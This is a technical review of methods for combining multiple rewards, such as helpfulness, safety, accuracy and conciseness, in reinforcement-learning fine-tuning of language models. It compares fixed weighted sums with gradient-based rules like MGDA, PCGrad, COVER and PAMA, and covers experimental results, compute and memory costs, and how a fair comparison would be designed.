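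Kurin and colleagues also repeated the Meta-World robot-task comparison that had favored PCGrad. They normalized the rewards for each minibatch, enlarged the replay buffer, and regularized the policy. With these changes, equal weights did about as well as PCGrad and MGDA on the 10-task set. On the 50-task set, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant. Kurin and colleagues think equal weights did badly in the original PCGrad paper because Yu and colleagues had not normalized the rewards.

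The specialized optimizers may act as regularizers. MGDA and PCGrad can stop where the gradients oppose each other, while gradient descent on the summed loss keeps going and may overfit. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to classify, the specialized optimizers delayed overfitting, but stopping gradient descent on the summed loss early gave comparable accuracy.

That explanation assumes a fixed training set. In RLHF the policy keeps generating new responses, so the nearest equivalent of overfitting is reward hacking. A gradient rule could look better in RLHF because its policy stays closer to the starting model, in which case a stronger KL penalty might produce the same improvement.

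Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) did tune the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*. They trained small networks to translate English into French and either Chinese, German or Romanian. They used the share of French examples, from 10% to 90%, as the weight. Nine shares and six learning rates gave 54 models per language pair, and the best formed a Pareto front.

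MGDA, GradNorm, PCGrad and two other methods, with their learning rates also tuned, matched the best trade-offs that weighted sums achieved for Chinese and German but did not improve on them. In most runs their task weights barely changed, so each method behaved like a weighted sum with fixed weights that nobody had chosen. With Romanian, which had far fewer training examples, weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best test results on both languages. The specialized optimizers ended near equal weights and did clearly worse.

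Xin and colleagues also found that tuning and evaluation choices can make comparisons between methods misleading. Many papers try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting the starting point of such a grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did. MGDA beat PCGrad and GradNorm when French counted for 90% of the score, but ranked behind them when the languages counted equally. On CelebA, different papers reported average errors for MGDA ranging from 8.25% to 10.82%.

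*Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tests CAGrad and PCGrad on DomainNet, a set of images from six domains such as sketches and clip art. Both averaged 42.8% accuracy, compared with 46.8% for equal loss weights. An automated search, which trains a group of models and adjusts their loss weights as they train, raised the average to 48.0% but lowered accuracy in two of the six domains.

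*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) makes the main theoretical objection, that weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues used the same argument to support dynamic reward weighting, and the same reply applies here. A developer can fill such gaps by choosing at random between two models for each prompt. The objection also supports gradient rules only if they reach the models that weighted sums miss, and MGDA and PCGrad offer little control over where they stop. Xin and colleagues' proof that weighted sums can reach the whole front covers only convex losses. For neural networks they rely on experiments, and they left reinforcement learning as an open question.

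### Nine methods on language models

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining rewards in reinforcement learning on language models. Five of them work on the rewards:

- equal fixed weights
- dynamic reward weighting
- PAMA
- a Lagrangian method, which sets minimum levels for all rewards but one
- Tchebycheff scalarization, which shifts weight toward rewards that are far below their best value so far

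Lu and Jiang classify the other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, as gradient-level methods. FAMO adjusts its weights according to how much each loss has just fallen. The study did not include PCGrad or CAGrad.

Nash-MTL takes its rule from bargaining theory. With two rewards, it looks for an update d = α_H g_H + α_S g_S whose weights satisfy

α_H (g_H · d) = 1 and α_S (g_S · d) = 1

Both equations contain the term α_H α_S (g_H · g_S). Subtracting one from the other gives α_H‖g_H‖ = α_S‖g_S‖, so each weight is inversely proportional to the length of its gradient. Nash-MTL therefore moves in the same direction as GAPO with p = 1 when there are two rewards, but the directions can differ when there are three, as in most of these experiments.

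The main experiments used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with three rewards that were each 0 or 1. Accuracy rewarded a correct final answer. Clarity rewarded visible steps and a marked answer. Conciseness rewarded a response shorter than the average response so far in training.

Lu and Jiang define interference as a reward falling from its peak by more than the noise level and more than 15% of its range while another reward improves. They ran ten methods, including their own, on three models, using REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient algorithm, without clipping. Of these 30 runs, 19 showed interference, and the reward that fell was always accuracy. Eighteen of the 19 were on two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

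On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell from its peak by 0.14 with equal weights and by 0.42 with MGDA. MGDA is supposed to improve every reward at each step, and Lu and Jiang had found few conflicts between the gradients. One possible cause is that MGDA gives more weight to short gradients. Once nearly every response counts as concise, the conciseness gradient is short and can get most of the weight. Lu and Jiang did not test this explanation.

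The result was the opposite on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where only equal weights showed interference, losing 0.20 from peak accuracy. Each method was run only once, so this is weak evidence against the weighted sum. When Lu and Jiang repeated the experiment with clipped GRPO, equal weights showed no interference on this model, but one of the other methods did.

Some fall in accuracy is normal even with a single reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained the Qwen2.5 base model three times on each reward alone. The table gives accuracy and response length at the end of training.

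| Rewards used in training | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |

Most of the drop under equal weights therefore comes from training on the rewards together. But the conciseness reward is unusual because it gets harder to earn during training. As responses get shorter, the average length falls, and later responses must be even shorter to earn the reward. A helpfulness or safety model with a fixed scoring rule doesn't get stricter in this way, so these results may overstate how often ordinary reward models would interfere.

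The same pattern appeared in larger models. Accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B and from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B, while Qwen3-8B-Base improved on every measure. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter results cover only equal weights, dynamic weighting, and Lu and Jiang's method, so the evidence on MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO comes only from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

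### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang explain interference with the covariance test described earlier, which they call the local covariance law. It follows from the form of a KL-penalized step. For each prompt, the best such step multiplies the probability of every response y by exp(η s(y)), where s is the combined score and η the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small η, the new probability is about

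p(y) · [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)]

where s̄ is the average score. Averaging any single reward r over these new probabilities shows that its expected value changes by η · Cov(r, s).

With only two possible responses, we can calculate every step of training. In the earlier example, a full answer to a borderline request has a total score of 3 and a refusal has a total of 1, while the safety reward is 0 for the answer and 1 for the refusal. Each step raises the log-odds of the answer by 2η, because the totals differ by 2. With η = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training proceeds as follows.

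| Step | Probability of the full answer | Expected safety | Covariance of safety with the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 88% | 0.12 | −0.21 |
| 20 | 98% | 0.02 | −0.04 |

The problem is visible in the covariance at the first step, before any safety is lost. The covariance also returns toward zero as the model stops refusing, because less variation remains to measure. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that a reward cannot be improved further or that training has already destroyed the behavior it rewards.

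The law predicts real training runs with mixed success. The table shows four rewards under equal weights. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks, and XSum asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles. IFEval tests whether responses follow checkable instructions, and its helpfulness reward is a word count capped at 150.

| Dataset and reward | Training prompts with negative covariance | Test score |
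|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness | 42% | fell by 0.04 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | under 1% | rose from 0.02 to 0.50, then fell to 0.36 |
| MBPP, programs that pass all tests | 0% | fell from 0.57 to 0.42 |
| XSum, coverage of the reference summary | 2% | fell from 0.24 to 0.05 |

The reward with the most negative covariances declined only slightly, and the largest losses came where the covariance was almost always positive. Lu and Jiang respond that the law describes a single small step and cannot account for a whole run.

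To explain why some models interfere and others don't, Lu and Jiang also analyze when training on the combined score converges at all. In this analysis, convergence is easier if the model already gives the best response a high probability and if the gradients from its tokens reinforce one another. They say the relevant quantities take too much compute to calculate for current models, so a developer can't use the analysis to predict which model will have trouble.

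### The COVER controller

Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting), uses the law to adjust weights during training. For each reward m, it measures the covariance between the reward and the clipped advantage weights that drive the policy update, and keeps a running average c̄_m. The developer sets a target c*_m. After each policy update, COVER changes the weight λ_m by

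ln λ_m ← ln λ_m + η_λ · max(0, c*_m − c̄_m)

where η_λ is a learning rate for the weights. A reward gains weight while its covariance is below the target, and no weight is ever reduced except relative to the others. If every covariance is above its target, COVER is a weighted sum with fixed weights. It needs no separate gradients.

COVER looked very effective in the single runs on MATH-500. On the Qwen2.5 base model, its accuracy fell 0.04 from its peak, compared with 0.14 for equal weights. Averages over repeated runs on the same model are less impressive; the next table gives them for different accuracy targets.

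| Accuracy target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 ± 0.033 | 0.149 ± 0.032 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 ± 0.032 | 0.165 ± 0.053 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 ± 0.017 | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 ± 0.027 | 0.117 ± 0.041 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 ± 0.042 | 0.101 ± 0.018 | 0.859 |

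Lu and Jiang's listed target of 0.15 did no better than equal weights. Higher targets helped, but the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. Lu and Jiang did not test putting 60% or 70% of the weight on accuracy from the start on MATH-500, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting the weights and how much came from giving accuracy more weight.

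The best target also depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 cut the drop over the first 210 steps from 0.36 to 0.19, while a target of 0.40 increased it to 0.49. Finding the right target therefore requires a search, and the same effort could have been spent tuning fixed weights.

COVER works best when a reward declines slowly. On MBPP it reduced the loss in passing programs from 0.141 to 0.090 but made the programs longer. It failed on XSum, where coverage lost almost half its value within ten steps. By then COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%, and the final score was the same as with equal weights. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER trades one reward for another and does not produce a Pareto improvement.

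Another weakness of COVER is that it cannot distinguish a reward that is already satisfied from one that training is failing to improve. On PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness stayed at its starting score of 0.999, so its covariance was close to zero and COVER raised its weight at every step, until it held about 70% of the total. This did no visible harm, since a reward that hardly varies has little effect on the update, but the extra weight would matter if harmful responses later became common.

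### Fixed unequal weights on IFEval

Lu and Jiang tested unequal fixed weights only on IFEval, with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table shows these runs alongside the four gradient-level methods. It lists the weights in the order helpfulness, constraint following and conciseness. Constraint following is the share of instructions that the response satisfies.

| Method | Helpfulness | Constraint following | Conciseness |
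|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.33 / 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
| Fixed, 0.34 / 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.764 ± 0.001 | 0.676 ± 0.020 | 0.863 ± 0.041 |
| Fixed, 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.954 ± 0.011 | 0.626 ± 0.003 | 0.923 ± 0.019 |
| Fixed, 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.993 ± 0.003 | 0.612 ± 0.010 | 0.957 ± 0.013 |
| MGDA | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.541 ± 0.026 | 0.959 ± 0.019 |
| GradNorm | 0.921 ± 0.123 | 0.675 ± 0.088 | 0.772 ± 0.193 |
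| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |
| FAMO | 0.998 ± 0.002 | 0.485 ± 0.016 | 0.987 ± 0.010 |
| COVER | 0.729 ± 0.026 | 0.714 ± 0.018 | 0.890 ± 0.024 |

None of the four gradient-level methods beat any of the fixed weightings on all three rewards. The last fixed weighting nearly beat MGDA on all three, scoring less than 0.01 lower on helpfulness and on conciseness and 0.07 higher on constraint following. Results from GradNorm and Nash-MTL also varied far more between runs than those from the fixed weights, so a developer who trained only once could get a model with very different scores from the averages in the table.

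A fixed weight of 0.55 on helpfulness raises helpfulness nearly as much as MGDA, which appears to gain almost 0.3 over equal weights. Equal weights alone would therefore have been a misleading baseline. This fits Xin and colleagues' finding in translation that, for each specialized optimizer, some fixed weighting could reach the same point.

For the second row, Lu and Jiang fixed the weights at COVER's own averages. COVER scored 0.714 on constraint following and the fixed version 0.676, which they take as a sign that the timing of the weight changes matters. But the fixed version was more helpful by a similar amount. Its weights are also almost identical to those in the first row, yet the helpfulness scores in those two rows differ by 0.05, so chance differences between runs seem large enough to account for COVER's advantage.

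The IFEval test also didn't search the weights thoroughly. None of the four weightings gave constraint following a weight above 0.35, so the table doesn't show how far a weighted sum could have raised the constraint-following score. The conciseness scores are hard to compare because each run measured conciseness against its own earlier responses.

### What a fair test would require

Lu and Jiang's study can't show whether the gains hold for helpfulness and safety. Its safety score had no room to improve, its helpfulness reward counted words, and its weighted sums used equal weights except on IFEval. Every method also used the same learning rate, although experiments by Xin and colleagues suggest that the learning rate can matter more than the method.

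A fair test would give the weighted sum as much compute as the gradient rule. If the gradient rule gets three runs at each of five settings, the weighted sum should get at least 15 runs, and more if each step of the gradient rule takes longer. The weights should be closely spaced, because the range that raises both rewards can be narrow. The Safe RLHF grid has no weights between 2 and 5, so it could have skipped most of the running example's range of 2 to 4. Both methods also need a search over learning rates and a separate set of validation prompts for choosing the settings.

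Repeating only the final run with new random seeds would understate the uncertainty, because much of the variation comes from the choice of settings. It is better to repeat the whole search, or at least to train the best few settings of each method several times.

The training pipelines should differ only in the rule for combining gradients. The baselines should therefore include both the usual sum of rewards and the plain sum of separate gradients, which accounted for more than half of ORPG's gain in harmlessness. Reporting each policy's KL divergence from the starting model would show whether one method had simply trained further than another.

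The prompts have to produce conflict between the rewards, which the prompts in ORPG's test of PCGrad did not. A suitable training set would include enough borderline and adversarial requests for the two reward models to disagree regularly, and the results would include how often the gradients conflicted.

The comparison should cover whole Pareto fronts, because the same weight has different effects in different methods. Choosing at random between two weighted-sum models already reaches any point on the straight line between them, so a gradient rule improves on this only if it reaches a point above that line.

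The judges should be independent of the reward models used in training, since GPT-4o's judgments disagreed with the reward models' scores in the GAPO study. Human raters or separately trained models could score the responses with the training method hidden. They should count harmful answers and needless refusals separately, since a model can give fewer harmful answers just by refusing more requests.

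## What do separate backward passes cost, and can they be avoided?

Each policy update starts with a forward pass, which computes the probability of every token in the sampled responses. A backward pass then computes the gradient, working from the output back to the first layer. A weighted sum needs only one backward pass, however many rewards it combines, because it merges their advantages before that pass. PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad need a separate gradient for each reward, which normally means one backward pass per reward and enough memory to store the gradients.

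### Storing a second gradient

A gradient has one number for every trainable parameter. For a model with 7 billion trainable parameters, the gradient takes 14 GB of memory in 16-bit precision or 28 GB in 32-bit precision, and a second reward's gradient adds the same amount.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, a second 16-bit gradient adds 14 GB to the 112 GB that training with Adam commonly uses, an increase of 12.5%. The 112 GB consists of 16-bit weights (14 GB), a 16-bit gradient (14 GB), a 32-bit copy of the weights (28 GB) and Adam's two running averages (56 GB). RLHF also needs a reward model, a cost model and usually a reference model, which add 42 GB if each has 7 billion parameters. The combined update needs no extra space because it can overwrite one of the two gradients.

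Most minibatches are too large to process at once, so training code splits them into microbatches and adds up their gradients in a buffer, which is called gradient accumulation. With two rewards, each needs its own buffer, because the rule uses both totals. Projecting within each microbatch and adding the results would be a different rule, with noisier gradients and more of the bias that noise causes.

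A developer who is short of memory can manage with one buffer at the price of more computation. For two rewards, the rules need only the lengths of the gradients and their inner product, and the inner product follows from three lengths:

g_H · g_S = ½ ( ‖g_H + g_S‖² − ‖g_H‖² − ‖g_S‖² )

In the running example, with g_H = (4, 0) and g_S = (−1, 1), this gives ½(10 − 16 − 2) = −4. The training code can compute the three vectors one after another in the same buffer and keep only their lengths. It then runs a final backward pass on the two objectives, using the rule's weights. This takes four backward passes instead of two.

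Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) reduces the memory needed on each device by dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer state among the devices. With eight devices, a second 16-bit gradient takes 1.75 GB on each. Each device computes its part of the two gradients' squared lengths and inner product, and the devices exchange only those three numbers.

Each device has processed different responses, so the devices must average the gradients over the whole minibatch before this step. Some training code postpones the averaging during accumulation to reduce communication, but each device then holds both gradients in full, which takes 28 GB instead of 3.5 GB.

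### Counting operations

A forward pass takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter and token, and a backward pass takes about 4. Half of the backward operations propagate gradients to earlier layers, and the other half compute the gradients of the weights. Training on one reward therefore takes about 6 operations per parameter and token. With two reward models that score the same responses, the two backward passes can share a forward pass, for a total of about 10. If the code repeats the forward pass, the total is about 12.

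A backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate values that each layer produced in the forward pass. Normally the code can discard a layer's activations as soon as the backward pass has used them. When two backward passes share a forward pass, the code has to keep the activations in memory until the second pass has used them, but it doesn't need a second set.

Activation memory grows with the number of tokens processed at once. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, storing only the input to each layer takes 0.26 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for eight responses of 1,000 tokens. Storing everything the backward pass needs takes very roughly 15 to 20 times as much.

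Many developers therefore use recomputation, also called gradient checkpointing. The forward pass saves only the layer inputs, and each backward pass recomputes the rest, which adds 2 units per backward pass. Li and colleagues used it for the policy and the critic in the GAPO experiments.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each of several selected weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension is called the rank. With rank 64, a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 524,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. If a 32-layer model has corrections of this size on four attention matrices per layer, storing a second gradient takes only 134 MB in 16-bit precision.

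LoRA saves less computation than memory. The backward pass no longer computes gradients for the frozen weights, but it still has to propagate gradients through the activations of every layer. The table gives the approximate computation per parameter and token, excluding the small amount added by the LoRA matrices.

| Training method | One reward | Two rewards, shared forward pass | Two rewards, separate forward passes |
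|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| All parameters, with recomputation | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| LoRA | 4 | 6 | 8 |

LoRA also changes which conflicts a gradient rule can detect. In the standard setup, one of the two thin matrices starts at zero and the other at random values. At the first step, only the matrix that starts at zero has a nonzero gradient, which is the full gradient multiplied by the random matrix. Two rewards can therefore conflict in the LoRA parameters but not in the full model, or the reverse, so conflict rates from LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't directly comparable.

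The gradient rules themselves add almost no computation. For 7 billion parameters, computing the three inner products and forming the weighted combination takes about 63 billion operations per minibatch. Training on a single token takes 42 billion, and a minibatch usually contains tens of thousands of tokens.

### Timings from training runs

Fang and colleagues timed each part of their default ORPG run on mathematics. They trained all parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight H200 GPUs, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens.

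| Part of the training step | Average seconds |
|---|---|
| Updating the policy | 474.4 |
| Generating responses | 211.1 |
| Log-probabilities under the policy that generated the responses | 48.6 |
| Log-probabilities under the reference model | 46.4 |
| Updating the weights used for generation | 3.9 |
| Computing advantages | 2.4 |
| Whole step | 788.9 |

The policy update took about 60% of the step. Fang and colleagues warn that the timers can overlap, but the six parts add up to 786.8 seconds, almost exactly the length of the whole step, so the overlap is probably small.

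The log isn't enough to determine how much of the update time came from computing separate gradients, because Fang and colleagues did not time a version with a single backward pass. Operation counts give a rough estimate. This run computed the gradient of its KL penalty separately, so it needed three backward passes. These take 14 units of compute with a shared forward pass or 18 with separate forward passes, compared with 6 for a single combined objective.

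If time is proportional to operations, a single-pass update would have taken about 158 to 203 seconds and the whole step about 473 to 518 seconds. By this estimate, ORPG's steps took 52% to 67% longer than single-pass steps, and the KL penalty accounted for half of the extra time. The true increase could be lower, because the measured update time also includes work that doesn't grow with the number of backward passes, such as the optimizer step.

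The full run of 100 steps took 175 GPU-hours, and by the same estimate a single-pass run would take 105 to 115. With the GPU time needed for three ORPG runs, a developer could instead do about four or five weighted-sum runs to try other weights.

In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison for a different method, timing GRPO with and without the gradient-based form of dynamic reward weighting on a tool-calling task with two rewards. Adding the weighting raised the average step time from 69.5 to 179.8 seconds (159%) on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 119.3 to 344.4 seconds (189%) on a 3-billion-parameter model.

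He and colleagues report that the gradient-based method needs one extra forward and backward pass per reward, so with two rewards it runs three passes where GRPO runs one. If all passes took equally long, the extra two would lengthen a training step by at most 200%, and only if GRPO spent the whole step on the policy update. Under the same assumption, an increase of 189% would leave only about 6% of GRPO's step for generation and everything else, so the extra passes were probably slower than the ordinary one. The timings also come from researchers who were proposing an alternative that needs less compute and had little reason to optimize this code.

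PCGrad and MGDA can combine the separate gradients directly, so they don't need the third pass. Skipping that pass in the same code would roughly halve the increase, to between 79% and 94%. ORPG's estimated overhead for two extra passes is much lower than the overhead measured here, so the overhead depends heavily on the code and on how long generation takes.

### Measuring only the last layer

Li and colleagues avoided storing full gradients in GAPO by using only the gradients of the policy's last layer. Their base model, Mistral-7B, has 32 transformer layers with about 218 million parameters each. If "last layer" means the last of these, each gradient takes 0.44 GB in 16-bit precision.

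This shortcut can save computation too. The two backward passes that measure the gradients can stop after one layer, and a single full pass then trains on the weighted objective. The total is about 6.25 units, compared with 6 for a fixed weighted sum. But with gradient accumulation, the weights aren't known until the code has processed the last microbatch, so the forward pass has to run twice, which raises the total to about 8.25 units. The GAPO runs used eight accumulation steps.

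With two rewards and p = 1, GAPO's solver always returns equal weights, so the last layer affects only the estimated gradient lengths. If the last layer contains the same share of each gradient's squared length, the ratio of the lengths is exact. If it instead contains 10% of the helpfulness gradient's squared length and 30% of the safety gradient's, the relative weight on safety in the running example would be 1.63 instead of 2.83. Safety would then fall, because 1.63 is below the lower limit of 2.

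With p = 1, GAPO's estimate of the ratio of two conflicting gradients' lengths can be off by a factor of up to 1/|cos| before one reward falls. This factor shrinks from 1.41 at a cosine similarity of −0.71 to 1.11 at −0.9, so the shortcut is least reliable when the conflict is strongest.

PCGrad, MGDA and GAPO with p = 2 also need the inner product of the gradients, and estimating it from the last layer may introduce a more serious error. Cai and colleagues found that conflict varies considerably between modules, so the gradients can be compatible in the last layer but conflict in the model as a whole, in which case PCGrad would leave the conflict uncorrected.

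If the GAPO code followed the formula in the paper's appendix, the shortcut had no effect on the published scores at p = 1.

A developer could also save time by computing full gradients only on every tenth minibatch and reusing the resulting weights for the next nine. With a shared forward pass, each minibatch would take 6.4 units on average, 7% more than with a fixed weighted sum. The weights would no longer respond to each minibatch, and every tenth minibatch would still need memory for two gradients.

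### MGDA-UB

Sener and Koltun designed MGDA-UB (UB stands for "upper bound"), a form of MGDA that needs less computation. It suits networks in which a large shared part turns the input into a representation Z and a small part for each task makes a prediction from Z. MGDA-UB solves the minimum-norm problem for the gradients with respect to Z, which require backward passes only through the small parts. One backward pass through the shared part then completes the update.

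He and Maghsudi restate the theorem behind this method. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of Z with respect to the shared parameters. If J has full rank, MGDA-UB either has reached a Pareto stationary point or improves every objective.

Full rank of J is not enough for the second part. Suppose the gradients with respect to Z are (4, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, so the minimum-norm solution is (0.15, 0.77). The shared parameters may move Z more easily in some directions than in others. If an update moves Z ten times as far along the first coordinate as along the second for the same signal, the change in Z is proportional to (0.15, 0.077). Its inner product with the safety gradient is −0.077, so safety falls even though J has full rank.

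A language model with two reward models has no separate part for each task, because both rewards act on the same token probabilities. He and Maghsudi therefore use these probabilities in place of Z, which reduces the problem to one about advantages. With u_i again for the gradient of response i's log-probability, and a_i and b_i for its two advantages, a weighted average of the objective gradients before any clipping is

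α g_H + (1 − α) g_S = (1/N) Σ [α a_i + (1 − α) b_i] · u_i

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its squared length is at most

(1/N²) · Σ [α a_i + (1 − α) b_i]² · Σ ‖u_i‖²

The last sum does not depend on α, so the bound is smallest when α minimizes the first sum. Minimizing the first sum is the minimum-norm problem for the two lists of advantages, so the earlier formula for α applies, with the lists in place of the gradients. The problem now involves a few hundred or thousand numbers instead of billions, and training needs only one backward pass.

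The bound does not account for how much the gradients of different responses overlap or how much those gradients differ in length. If the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the α that minimizes the bound is also the one MGDA finds. These are the same conditions under which the cosine equals the correlation between advantages. When they do not hold, the combined step can lower one reward, because the advantages do not measure how training on one prompt changes the responses to another.

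This version of MGDA-UB adds little when both rewards are normalized. If GRPO divides each reward's advantages by their own standard deviation and both rewards vary on every prompt, the two advantage vectors have the same norm, so α is always ½. The method then sums the normalized advantages with equal weights, as GDPO does.

### PAMA

To derive their own method, PAMA, from the same bound, He and Maghsudi drop the average over tokens and treat each reward's advantage as a single number. The weighted average closest to zero is then zero if the advantages have different signs, and otherwise it is the advantage closest to zero.

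PAMA also sets every negative advantage to zero before combining the rewards. The pseudocode appears to apply the rule to each response separately. If so, a response's combined advantage is the smaller of its two advantages, and is positive only if the response beat the baseline on both rewards.

This can favor good compromises. For the borderline request described earlier, a full answer scores 3 on helpfulness and 0 on safety, a refusal scores 0 and 1, and a partial answer scores 2 and 1. If all three are equally common, only the partial answer is above average on both rewards, so only it gets a positive combined advantage. An equal-weight sum would give the full and partial answers the same score of 3.

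However, if the model produces only full answers and refusals, PAMA makes no update. That is reasonable for this one prompt, because no shift in probability can raise both rewards, but the rule can miss improvements across prompts. The table gives an example with two equally likely responses to each prompt.

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | −1 |
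| 1 | B | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | C | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 1 | −4 |

Every response has one negative advantage, so PAMA gives all four a combined advantage of zero and stops. This point isn't Pareto stationary, because making A and C more probable by the same amount would raise both rewards. An equal-weight sum would make that update. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof treats the advantages as single numbers.

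He and Maghsudi also claim that PAMA reduces the computation from O(n²d) to O(n), where n is the number of rewards and d the number of parameters. For ten rewards and ten billion parameters, they give roughly 10¹² operations for methods such as MGDA and 10 for PAMA. These figures cover choosing the weights. Training a model of that size on only about 17 tokens also takes 10¹² operations.

PAMA saves mainly by avoiding ten backward passes and ten stored gradients, neither of which the paper's operation count includes. PAMA still needs a forward pass, a backward pass and a value head for each reward to estimate advantages. The paper's more useful claim is that PAMA needs about the same computational resources as PPO with one reward.

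Other experiments contradict He and Maghsudi's claim that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad are infeasible for large language models. Fang and colleagues ran PCGrad and CAGrad on all the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model, and Cai and colleagues ran PCGrad on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. He and Maghsudi trained their own largest model, LLaMA-2 7B, on a single 48 GB GPU using LoRA of rank 64, so a second gradient would have needed little memory.

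PAMA's results on the larger models are mixed. On GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), PAMA raised both humor and response length. A fixed weighted sum mainly improved length, and MGDA-UB did worse on both as training continued. The table gives the test scores for LLaMA-2 7B, trained to produce harmless, long responses.

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | −0.28 | 9.08 |
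| Fixed weighted sum | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |

None of the three methods beat another on both rewards. PAMA had the lowest length reward, equivalent to about 440 characters per response, compared with about 1,270 for MGDA-UB, although He and Maghsudi conclude that PAMA optimizes both objectives effectively. The experiments on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 used one random seed each.

PAMA also removes negative advantages, which the MGDA-UB baseline keeps, so some of PAMA's stability may come from that change instead of the way it combines rewards.

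### Adjusting advantages before one backward pass

GDPO and GD²PO also work on advantages, so they need only one backward pass. GDPO, which normalizes the rewards separately before adding them, took 3% to 4% longer per step than GRPO when He and colleagues timed both.

The table compares the scores of GDPO and gradient-based weighting, which requires more compute. The tool-calling columns give accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The last column gives the sum of the quality and conciseness scores for summaries of Reddit posts, with a maximum of 20.

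| Method | Tool calling, 1.5B | Tool calling, 3B | Summaries, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 33.41% | 35.60% | 18.76 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO with gradient-based weights | 33.93% | 36.43% | 18.94 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on the smaller model but lower on the larger one. Gradient-based weighting gave similarly inconsistent results when used with GRPO, despite more than doubling the time per step. The scores are averages over four evaluations, which don't capture variation between training runs, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

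SAW, proposed by He and colleagues, addresses a weakness they see in GDPO. Once the model has nearly mastered a reward, the remaining differences between responses' scores may be mostly noise, but GDPO's normalization makes them as large as any other reward's differences. In their example, deviations of 0.05 become advantages of 1.41. SAW therefore weights each reward by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean. This added less than 3% to the time per step.

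SAW is harder to justify for safety. Suppose safety and helpfulness are each scored 0 or 1, and 99% of responses are safe while half are helpful. The coefficients of variation are 0.10 for safety and 1.00 for helpfulness, so safety gets 9% of the weight, even though the rare harmful responses may be the ones the developer most wants to correct. Lu and Jiang's COVER controller would instead keep raising the safety weight as long as safety's covariance was below its target.

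The coefficient also depends on a reward model's arbitrary zero point. If both rewards have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, they get equal weight. Adding 10 to every safety score changes no preference between responses but reduces safety's share of the weight from 50% to 14%. He et al. acknowledge this problem and suggest other ways to scale learned rewards.

Fang and colleagues describe GD²PO as filtering out conflicting advantages and reweighting prompt groups. Filtering could also remove useful information. For example, a refusal often scores high on safety and low on helpfulness, but a developer may still want the model to learn from it. In the ORPG experiments on helpfulness and safety, GD²PO and GDPO both scored less than 0.1 points above GRPO on each reward.

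On mathematics, with rewards for correctness and brevity, all three single-pass baselines lost accuracy. The table gives averages over five benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.52% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.69% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.35% | 1,392 |
| GD²PO | 60.26% | 1,456 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.04% | 2,400 |
| Full ORPG | 66.66% | 2,554 |

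The plain sum doesn't require separate gradients, although these results seem to favor them. Its weights are fixed, so a developer can add the two clipped objectives and get the same gradient from one backward pass. Most of its lead over GRPO probably comes from how Fang and colleagues computed the length advantage. They compared lengths only among correct responses to the same problem, so a wrong answer gained nothing from being short.

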